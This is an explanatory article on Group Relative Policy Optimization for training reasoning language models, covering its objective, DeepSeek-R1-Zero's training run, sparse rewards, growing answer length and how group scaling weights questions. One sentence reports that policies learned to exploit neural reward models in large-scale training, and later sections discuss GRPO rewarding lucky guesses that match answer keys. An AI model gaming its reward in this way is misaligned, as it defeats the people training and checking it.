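# Sparse rewards and growing answer length in GRPO training of reasoning models

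## How GRPO trains a model to reason

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training large language models, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes several answers to each question, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by Shao and colleagues on a small mathematics model. It became famous a year later, when DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *G3PO* (2026) notes that many researchers now regard GRPO as the successor to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the once dominant algorithm from which it was developed.

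GRPO training has run into two problems since then. The model learns little from questions that it almost never or almost always gets right, and its answers tend to grow longer during training, sometimes with no gain in accuracy. Both problems can be traced to the method's formulas.

### Tokens, policy and reward

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats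 the next token as the action, the question plus everything written so far as the state, and the language model itself as the policy. The usual notation $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ means the probability that the policy $\pi$, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token $o_t$ after the question $q$ and the earlier tokens $o_{<t}$.

Wolfe points out in *GRPO++* that a reasoning model has the same structure as any other language model. The difference is that it writes a chain of reasoning before its final answer. This is free text that may contain a plan, some algebra, a check and a second attempt. Every later token depends on this text, so good reasoning can make a correct answer more likely, but each additional token requires more computation.

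Earlier chatbot training relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that model with an automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) credits open training recipes such as Tulu 3 with standardizing the approach. For mathematics, the verifier (the program that does the scoring) may compare the final answer with an answer key; for code, it runs the submitted program against test cases. The reward is typically 1 or 0 and is given only once, at the end of a chain that may be several thousand tokens long.

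### The policy gradient, and why PPO needs a second network

Turning that number into a change in the model is the job of the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces it to a product of two things, which in the notation above reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}).$$

The gradient term on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make token $o_t$ more likely. $A_t$ is a number that measures how good the outcome was. The update makes the token more likely in that context if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Training adds up these updates over all the tokens of many sampled answers, without ever showing the model a correct solution.

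The raw reward could serve as $A_t$, but learning would be noisy. With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer would contribute nothing to the gradient, and a correct answer to a trivial question would count as much as a correct answer to a very hard one. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy would normally get in that situation. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the average gradient unchanged and only reduces its variance. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse than usual the attempt went.

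PPO gets its baseline from a second neural network, the value network or critic. At every token, the critic predicts the reward still to come from the answer so far. This takes a lot of memory and compute, since the critic is usually about as large as the policy and has to train alongside it. Shen and colleagues count four models in a standard PPO set-up for chatbots: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference copy of the policy. The critic is also hard to train well because, as *DeepSeekMath* observes, normally only the last token receives a reward, but the critic has to be accurate at every token. Long reasoning makes this harder, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), because a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote at the start, so the first half of its answer is a poor guide to the final score.

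### The group average in place of the critic

GRPO drops the critic. For each question it samples a group of $G$ complete answers, called rollouts, and uses their average reward as the baseline. If $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The numerator compares the rollout's reward with those of the other attempts at the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards puts every group on a common scale. Every token in a rollout then receives the same advantage.

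*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* estimates that dropping the critic saves roughly half of training memory and compute. Using a rule-based verifier also removes the need for a reward model. But credit assignment is coarser without a critic. A critic can in principle detect that an answer went wrong at its fortieth line, whereas GRPO only scores the whole answer against the group average.

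DeepSeek's own comparison suggests that this coarseness reduces accuracy very little. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an experiment that trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the MATH problem set with each algorithm. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when the parameter $\lambda$ had its usual value of 0.95, but came close to GRPO once the researchers tuned it to 1.0. $\lambda$ governs how far PPO's advantages rely on the critic's predictions instead of the actual reward. At 1.0 the critic supplies only a baseline, so PPO did best when it used its critic least. Since the two algorithms ended up nearly level in accuracy, the case for GRPO in that experiment was that it needed less computation and was easier to tune.

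### The full objective

In the form that *DeepSeekMath* gave it, GRPO adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}\right],$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $o_{i,t}$ under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under an earlier policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, both given the question and the tokens before it.

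$\mathbb E$ is an average over questions and the groups sampled for them, $o_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the rollouts, so the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more or less likely $o_{i,t}$ has become since sampling.

GRPO takes its clipping from PPO. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the minimum applies this limit in only one direction. The gradient is zero for a token with a positive advantage once it is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was at sampling, and for a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. A token that has moved the wrong way still gets its full gradient. According to *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, most algorithms set $\varepsilon$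 to 0.2 by default.

On the first update after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping matters only when the same batch of rollouts is used for several updates. The *DeepSeekMath* run made one update per batch. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon = 10$ for the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before the upper limit applies. The lower limit is then below zero and never applies, because ratios can't be negative.

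The factor $1/|o_i|$ averages over the tokens of each rollout before the objective averages over rollouts, so a short answer and a long one carry equal total weight. This averaging affects how long the answers become. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* lacks this factor and uses one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. The published equations therefore leave some doubt about which averaging DeepSeek's best-known run used.

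The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek estimates the drift at each token as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

with both probabilities taken for the token in question. The estimate is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. PPO normally subtracts its penalty from the reward at every token, so the penalty adds up along the answer; *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may hold answers short without anyone intending it. GRPO puts the penalty in the objective instead.

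Many later recipes leave the penalty out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that its original purpose was to keep the policy where a learned reward model was accurate, which is not a concern with a rule-based verifier. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway.

### One group of eight

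For example, the policy might sample eight rollouts for the question "What is the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 13?", whose answer is 9. The rollouts begin differently because the program draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities, and they diverge further as they continue. Rollouts 3 and 6 give the correct answer, and the other six are wrong.

The verifier compares each final answer with the key and returns the rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, computed as Shen and colleagues write it, with division by $G$, is

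$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.75^2+6\times 0.25^2}{8}}=\sqrt{0.1875}\approx 0.433.$$

Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. GRPO pushes each of the two correct rollouts up three times as hard as it pushes each of the six wrong ones down.

Suppose that, before the update, the policy gave a probability of 0.30 to a token in rollout 3 that begins the useful observation that $7^{12}$ leaves remainder 1. This token has an advantage of 1.73, as does every other token in the rollout. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, successive updates on this batch can raise its probability to 0.36 before its own gradient vanishes. For a token with probability 0.30 in one of the wrong rollouts, the updates lower the probability towards 0.24.

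Rollout 5 may have made the same useful step and then got the final multiplication wrong. The useful step gets $-0.58$ along with the error. GRPO corrects for this only by averaging over many groups. If the step helps, it will appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, and the upward pushes will eventually outweigh the downward ones. After the updates, the trainer discards the eight rollouts, and the changed policy produces new ones for the next questions. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the group would have contributed no reward gradient.

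### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeekMath* first used GRPO, on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions. The team sampled 64 rollouts per question, capped each at 1,024 tokens, and scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model. The company skipped the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. It used a short template to ask for a reasoning process followed by an answer, without advice on how to reason.

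Each response's score was the sum of two rule-based rewards, weighted equally. The accuracy reward checked the final answer against a reference, or ran submitted code on test cases. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the designated tags. Neither reward depended on length. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

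In the run that *DeepSeek-R1* reports, each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. The run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and made 16 updates from each batch. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the current policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the KL penalty limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it moved overall. The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, at an estimated rental cost of $202,000.

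During training, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025, had reported a final single-attempt figure of 71.0%. On the MATH set, accuracy improved most on the hardest level, from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels reached 90% or more early on and stayed there. The model's writing was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

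Meanwhile, the average answer grew throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent as at the start, though longer answers would contain more of them even if the style had stayed the same. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

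DeepSeek interpreted the longer answers as the model learning to spend more time on hard problems, a development "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That claim is a little too strong given the paper's own evidence, because the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. But the jump also supports DeepSeek's broader interpretation, since accuracy rose along with the limit.

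Accuracy and answer length rose together in a single run, so it is unclear from that run which caused the other. Two months after the release, Liu and colleagues argued that part of the growth in length might come from a bias in the GRPO objective rather than from better reasoning. This bias could lengthen answers, especially wrong ones, whether or not the extra text helped.

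## Why rare success leaves most questions without a learning signal

A bias in how GRPO averages over tokens can only affect groups whose advantages are not all zero. In several published runs, more than half of the groups had zero advantages because their rollouts were all wrong or all correct. GRPO's rewards are sparse mainly in the sense that the policy may almost never get one on a hard question. They are also sparse within each answer, because even a successful rollout gets a single score, which GRPO applies to thousands of tokens without distinguishing the tokens that contributed to it.

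### When all the rollouts agree

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt. The $G$ rollouts are independent samples, so all of them are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a zero-advantage group is the sum:

$$P(\text{zero advantage}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

When all eight answers in a group receive the same reward, the advantage formula gives 0/0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the result 0. A bigger reward for correct answers would not help, because the eight rewards would still be equal.

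| Success rate $p$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 32.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With eight rollouts, a question that the policy solves 1% of the time produces a mixed group about once in every 13 times it comes up. When $p$ is very small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly $Gp$, so doubling the group size doubles that chance but also doubles the compute needed to generate the rollouts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses the formula to define a threshold success rate, below which every advantage is zero in most groups. This threshold is about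 8% for groups of eight and about 1% for groups of 64.

The formula applies to one question at a time, so average accuracy across a training set is a poor guide to how many groups provide a learning signal. If the policy solved half of the questions 1% of the time and the other half 99% of the time, its average accuracy would be 50%, but 92% of groups of eight answers would have zero advantages.

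In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had attempted each problem 64 times, and many of its success rates were close to 0 or 1. They calculated that 59% of groups would have zero advantages at $G=4$, 44% at $G=8$ and 17% at $G=64$. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the formula's 44%.

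They also say that no group size would help with 11.2% of the problems, because the model solved them in either none or all of 64 attempts. That claim is too strong, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no successes in 64 attempts. With more sampling, the model would probably solve some of these problems.

### Rates in actual training runs

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, logged the first 200 steps of training for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Each step used 256 mathematics questions, with eight rollouts per question. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, all eight rollouts were wrong on 61.5% of questions and all eight were correct on 4.8%. For the largest, with 4 billion, the figures were 30.1% and 21.1%. Because the larger model had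 fewer questions with all rollouts wrong but more with all rollouts correct, the usable share of rollouts rose only from 34% to 49%.

Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 16 rollouts per question, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Less, Learn More* that every rollout was wrong on 33.6% of questions for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures leave out groups in which every rollout was correct. The combined share of all-wrong and all-correct groups can temporarily rise much higher. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* reports 85% at the worst point of training.

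Counting only the all-wrong groups can greatly understate how many groups give no learning signal. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, studied a 1.7-billion-parameter model that rewrites search queries. Under the simplest reward they tried, a rewrite scored 1 if the search then found a passage containing the answer, and 0 otherwise. At $G=8$, 18.34% of groups were all wrong, and only 6.5% had any difference in reward. If the two figures describe the same groups, about three-quarters were all correct.

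The model trained on this reward found the answer among the top ten results for about 81% of questions. If every question had had that success rate, fewer than one group in five would have had zero advantages. The actual share was much higher, which suggests that success depended mostly on the question and very little on how the model phrased the query.

### What happens to the batch

A zero-advantage group takes up a place in the batch but adds no reward gradient. In the 0.6-billion-parameter run by Yoo and colleagues, only about 86 of the 256 questions in each step were usable on average. If the usable groups are independent and about equally noisy, the ratio of noise to signal is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so here it would be about 1.7 times as large as if all 256 were usable. *DAPO* raises the same concern about its own training, that the gradient becomes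 weaker and more variable as the effective batch shrinks.

The model still has to generate the wasted rollouts, and generation takes most of the compute in GRPO training. If a fraction $s$ of groups have zero advantages, filling a batch with usable groups takes $1/(1-s)$ times as many questions, or about three times as many in that run. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 46 million tokens in zero-advantage groups during a GRPO run on the MATH problem set with $G=8$.

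These groups produce a gradient only when the objective includes a KL penalty, and that gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The penalty applies to every rollout, whereas the reward gradient comes only from mixed groups, so the penalty gains relative weight as mixed groups become rarer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case, a training run on 190 MATH questions for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had given either 512 correct answers or 512 wrong ones. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

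The resulting loss of accuracy is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues compared checkpoints from a stronger and a weaker GRPO variant. They found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong questions and the test score, measured relative to the stronger variant at the same step. But a model that has learned more fails completely on fewer questions, so the correlation would appear even if all-wrong groups did not hold the weaker variant back. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

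The same team cut the group size from 16 rollouts to 8, 4 and 2, which lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 34.0% to 32.1%, 31.3% and 28.2%. The advantages are all zero more often in smaller groups, but smaller groups also make the baseline noisier and reduce the total number of rollouts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of zero-advantage groups.

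Another way to test their importance is to leave out the questions most likely to produce them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.6% on five benchmarks after training without the questions it had initially failed eight times out of eight, compared with 46.7% after training on the full set. The difference is too small to show that leaving the questions out helped, but they evidently contributed little. Training on only those questions left the model at 35.5%, slightly below its 36.1% before training. The paper attributes part of the harm to GRPO reinforcing lucky guesses that matched the answer key.

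These results show that GRPO learns little from hard questions, not that such questions are useless for training. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) followed questions whose sampled answers were all wrong at an early checkpoint, and found that under GRPO the model improved on them only slowly, through what it learned from other questions.

### Why mastered questions drop out

Questions also stop providing a learning signal once the policy almost always answers them correctly. At $p=0.5$, a group of eight answers almost always includes both correct and incorrect ones. At $p=0.95$, all eight answers are correct in 66% of groups, so their advantages are zero. At $p=0.99$, this happens in 92% of groups. As training raises $p$, the policy has fewer and fewer questions to learn from, unless it starts solving harder ones at the same rate.

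In the MATH run by Yu and colleagues, 58.8% of the 16,882 logged steps had identical rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training, even though the model was improving. *DAPO* also reports that the number of questions the model always answers correctly rises steadily, and it keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both correct and incorrect answers.

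In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, with starting difficulties taken from Big-Math, the share of zero-advantage groups also rose towards 100% as training went on. But each simulated question had its own one-parameter policy, so progress on one could not help with another. A language model can transfer what it learns, which may keep bringing new questions within its ability. In *DAPO*'s training run, the share of groups with all answers correct levelled off well below 100%.

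Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) argue in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO benefits from a natural curriculum, because its gradient comes from questions at the edge of the policy's ability. This curriculum applies only to the gradient, since standard GRPO generates as many rollouts for a question the policy has mastered, or cannot yet solve, as for one it can learn from.

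A question that gives zero advantages at one point in training may still be useful later. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes runs that returned such questions to the pool. By the final steps, three-quarters of the usable groups came from questions that had earlier been too hard or too easy, in roughly equal numbers. The model had begun to solve some of the hard questions and to fail occasionally on questions it used to answer perfectly.

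### One score for thousands of tokens

Even when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, GRPO compares only whole answers. In the earlier example with $7^{100}$, suppose that the rollout with a useful step and a final error had a 25% chance of success at the start, 60% after the useful step and zero after the error. Ideally, each step would get credit for the change it made, which is +0.35 for the useful step and −0.60 for the error. GRPO doesn't estimate these chances. Before scaling, it gives every token −0.25, the sum of the two changes, even in the useful step. Mishra and colleagues prove that every token in a rollout must get the same credit, because neither the reward still to come nor the group-average baseline depends on the position in the rollout.

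Averaging over many rollouts corrects misplaced credit only slowly. Suppose half of the rollouts contain a useful step, and 30% of these succeed, compared with 10% of the others. The average reward is 0.2, so tokens in the useful step get an unscaled advantage of +0.8 in 30% of cases and −0.2 in the other 70%. Their average advantage is +0.1, which has the right sign, but the standard deviation is 0.46, so the step has to appear about 84 times before its average advantage is twice the standard error. A step with half the effect needs roughly four times as many appearances. In a group where every rollout fails, the step gets no credit.

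Yu and colleagues tried to measure how often GRPO gives a step the wrong sign. They took a GRPO-trained model's answers to 500 MATH problems and had another language model divide them into steps and judge each one without knowing whether the final answer was right. In the wrong answers, 51.5% of the steps were locally correct, and GRPO would discourage all of them. In the correct answers, 6.6% of the steps were wrong, and GRPO would reinforce them. The 51.5% figure probably overstates the damage, because discouraging a locally correct step may be reasonable if it follows from an earlier mistake or doesn't help solve the problem. Both figures also depend on the judging model's accuracy.

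Tokens with equal advantages can still receive different updates, because the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ is small for a token that the policy was almost certain to write and larger for one it was unsure about. In a separate experiment on 2,460 correctly answered problems, the same team randomly replaced either the 5% of tokens where the model had been least certain or the 5% where it had been most certain. Replacing the uncertain tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much. GRPO therefore already makes larger updates at many of the tokens that matter, but it still makes a good decision in a failed answer less likely.

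Sampling more rollouts may add less variety than one would expect. Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a model from Nvidia, on the school-level word problems in GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8. For selected layers of the network, they stacked each rollout's contribution to the gradient into a matrix and calculated its effective rank,

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

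where the $s_i$ are the singular values of the matrix. This is roughly the number of independent directions that carry most of the gradient. It stayed at about 2 for every group size. For a group of two that is already the maximum, so the interesting result is that groups of four and eight hardly exceeded it. Larger groups still learned faster, apparently because extra rollouts gave a better estimate of the same few directions.

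The paper suggests two causes: the advantages in a group sum to zero, and rollouts for the same question resemble each other. The zero sum can remove at most one direction, so it can't explain a fall from eight directions to two. Similar rollouts are the more plausible cause, but the paper presents this as a hypothesis, and its evidence comes from one model on one fairly easy set of problems.

The analysis also considers tasks that give a reward at each of several stages, where one score for the whole attempt is even cruder. An action at the third stage gets credit for rewards from the first two, which it could not have influenced. Mishra and colleagues call this a bias that grows with every stage. It does bias the estimate of how good that action was. But the earlier rewards, like the baseline, leave the average unscaled gradient unchanged because they do not depend on the next token. They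 do add noise, so the policy needs more rollouts to learn the same thing.

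## How scaling rewards within a group changes what counts

A group with both correct and wrong answers provides a training signal, but its answers do not all count equally. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the weight of each answer depends on how many others in the group were right. The division is the disputed step, and some later versions of GRPO leave it out.

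### Advantages in a mixed group

Let $p$ now stand for the share of correct answers in one group, and $P$ for the policy's underlying chance of answering the question correctly. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is $p$. A share $p$ of the rewards lies $1-p$ above the mean and the rest lie $p$ below it, so the variance is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$. The two possible advantages are therefore

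$$\hat A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum of absolute advantages | Same sum without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 | 1.75 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 | 3.00 |
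| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 | 1.75 |

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes the pattern as adaptive weighting. GRPO mainly reinforces rare successes on hard questions and mainly discourages rare failures on easy ones. Subtracting the mean already has some of this effect. It gives a correct answer an advantage of 0.875 when one of eight answers is correct and 0.5 when four are, a ratio of 1.75. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that ratio to 2.65.

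### The difficulty bias

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each question has relative to the others. In a group of $G$ answers, of which a fraction $p$ are correct, the absolute advantages sum to $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $2Gp(1-p)$ without it. A group with one correct answer out of eight therefore has 66% of the weight of a group with four correct under GRPO, but only 44% if GRPO just subtracts the mean. Liu and colleagues named this the question-level difficulty bias. The name can mislead, because an evenly split group still has the most weight. The division only raises the weight of very hard and very easy questions relative to that group.

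"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" calls dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards a bias because that term does not appear in the derived gradient of expected reward. Reinforcement learning programs often rescale advantages, but usually across a whole batch, which multiplies the advantages for every question by the same factor. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both the division by standard deviation and the division by answer length.

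Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the update from one mixed group, leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens:

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}),\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{correct}}$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers, and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same average over the wrong ones. Without the division by $\sigma$, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$. Both versions push the policy in the same direction for any one question, so the division only affects how much each question contributes to the total update.

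Across many questions, this scaling changes what training maximises. With very large groups, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt P$, while training without the division maximises the average of $P$, which is ordinary accuracy. Raising a question from 5% to 10% accuracy adds 0.19 to its $2\arcsin\sqrt P$, as does raising one from 90% to 95%, but raising one from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) similarly finds that GRPO maximises an increasing function of $P$ for groups of a fixed size. Solving every question maximises both averages, but the two goals differ when the model cannot improve on every question at once.

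Dividing by the standard deviation favors very easy and very hard questions less at the group sizes people use. Bay and Yearick used the success rates recorded in Big-Math to calculate that, with very large groups, questions solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would get 24.7% of the total gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. Most groups for such questions have zero advantages, so the division cannot increase their weight.

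### How GRPO amplifies success

Mroueh used the two advantages to work out how far GRPO can raise the success rate on a question. The analysis ignores clipping, keeps the KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, and assumes that training finds the best possible policy in each round before sampling again. That policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{\hat A/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. All correct answers have one advantage and all wrong answers another, so the odds of success after round $n$ are

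$$\frac{P_n}{1-P_n}=\frac{P_{\text{ref}}}{1-P_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{P_{n-1}(1-P_{n-1})}}\right).$$

The exponent is the gap between the two advantages, divided by $\beta$. The full version adds a tiny constant under the square root to keep the exponent finite. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the success rate after every round, and any value it settles at, is above the reference model's. If the reference model never solves a question, though, the success rate stays at zero.

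Suppose the reference model solves a question 1% of the time. With a very strong penalty of $\beta=5$, the success rate rises to 7%, falls to 2% and then settles near 3%. With $\beta=1$, it exceeds 99% after one round.

Success would still increase without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers would always be 1, and the odds of success would grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The division at least doubles the exponent, and increases it most when success is rare or almost certain.

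Mroueh also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with $\beta=0.1$ and groups of 16. Average success on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but success on questions the model had never solved barely changed. At that $\beta$, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, which would bring the success rate close to 100% on almost any question the model occasionally solves. A real run takes a limited number of gradient steps and uses the same parameters for every question, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

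### Why a harsher penalty for wrong answers does nothing

Someone designing a reward might expect that scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would discourage mistakes more strongly. Under GRPO it makes no difference. Suppose that every reward $R_i$ in a group becomes $aR_i+b$, with $a>0$. The mean becomes $a\operatorname{mean}(R)+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\operatorname{std}(R)$, so the new advantage is

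$$\frac{aR_i+b-a\operatorname{mean}(R)-b}{a\operatorname{std}(R)}=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

which is the old one. Changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1 is the case $a=2$, $b=-1$. With only two outcomes, any pair of rewards in which correct answers score higher gives the same advantages, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds the same thing for a question with two possible answers: in large groups, the advantage depends on which answer has the higher reward and not on how much higher it is.

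For the same reason, giving 10 points instead of 1 for a correct answer to a difficult question does not make the question count more, and raising the rewards does not strengthen them relative to the KL penalty. In Dr. GRPO, adding a constant to the rewards still has no effect, but multiplying them by $a$ multiplies the update by $a$. If there is a third outcome, such as a separate score for unfinished answers, the values matter again, because shifting and rescaling do not change the relative spacing of three rewards.

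### Lucky guesses on hard questions

A group's only correct answer gets a large advantage whether the model solved the problem or guessed. In a group of 16 the advantage is $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.87$, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, call the part that comes from guessing a spurious advantage. They write the success rate as

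$$P=P_r+(1-P_r)P_g,$$

where $P_r$ is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning and $P_g$ the chance of getting it some other way. Suppose a model can reason its way to the answer of a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random. It will be right 32.5% of the time, and more than two-thirds of its correct answers will be guesses.

Lucky guesses are less likely on mathematics problems without answer options. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 MATH training problems by the form of their answers and classed 56% as guessable, mostly because the answer was a small integer or a simple fraction. Guessing is harder than that figure suggests, since about two-fifths of these answers are in a category of integers between −100 and 100, where a random guess is right only 0.5% of the time. Answering "2" to every problem scores 2.69%. The paper also reports that picking at random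 from the ten most common answers scores 20.6%, but random picking cannot beat always giving the most common answer, so the 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is one of those ten.

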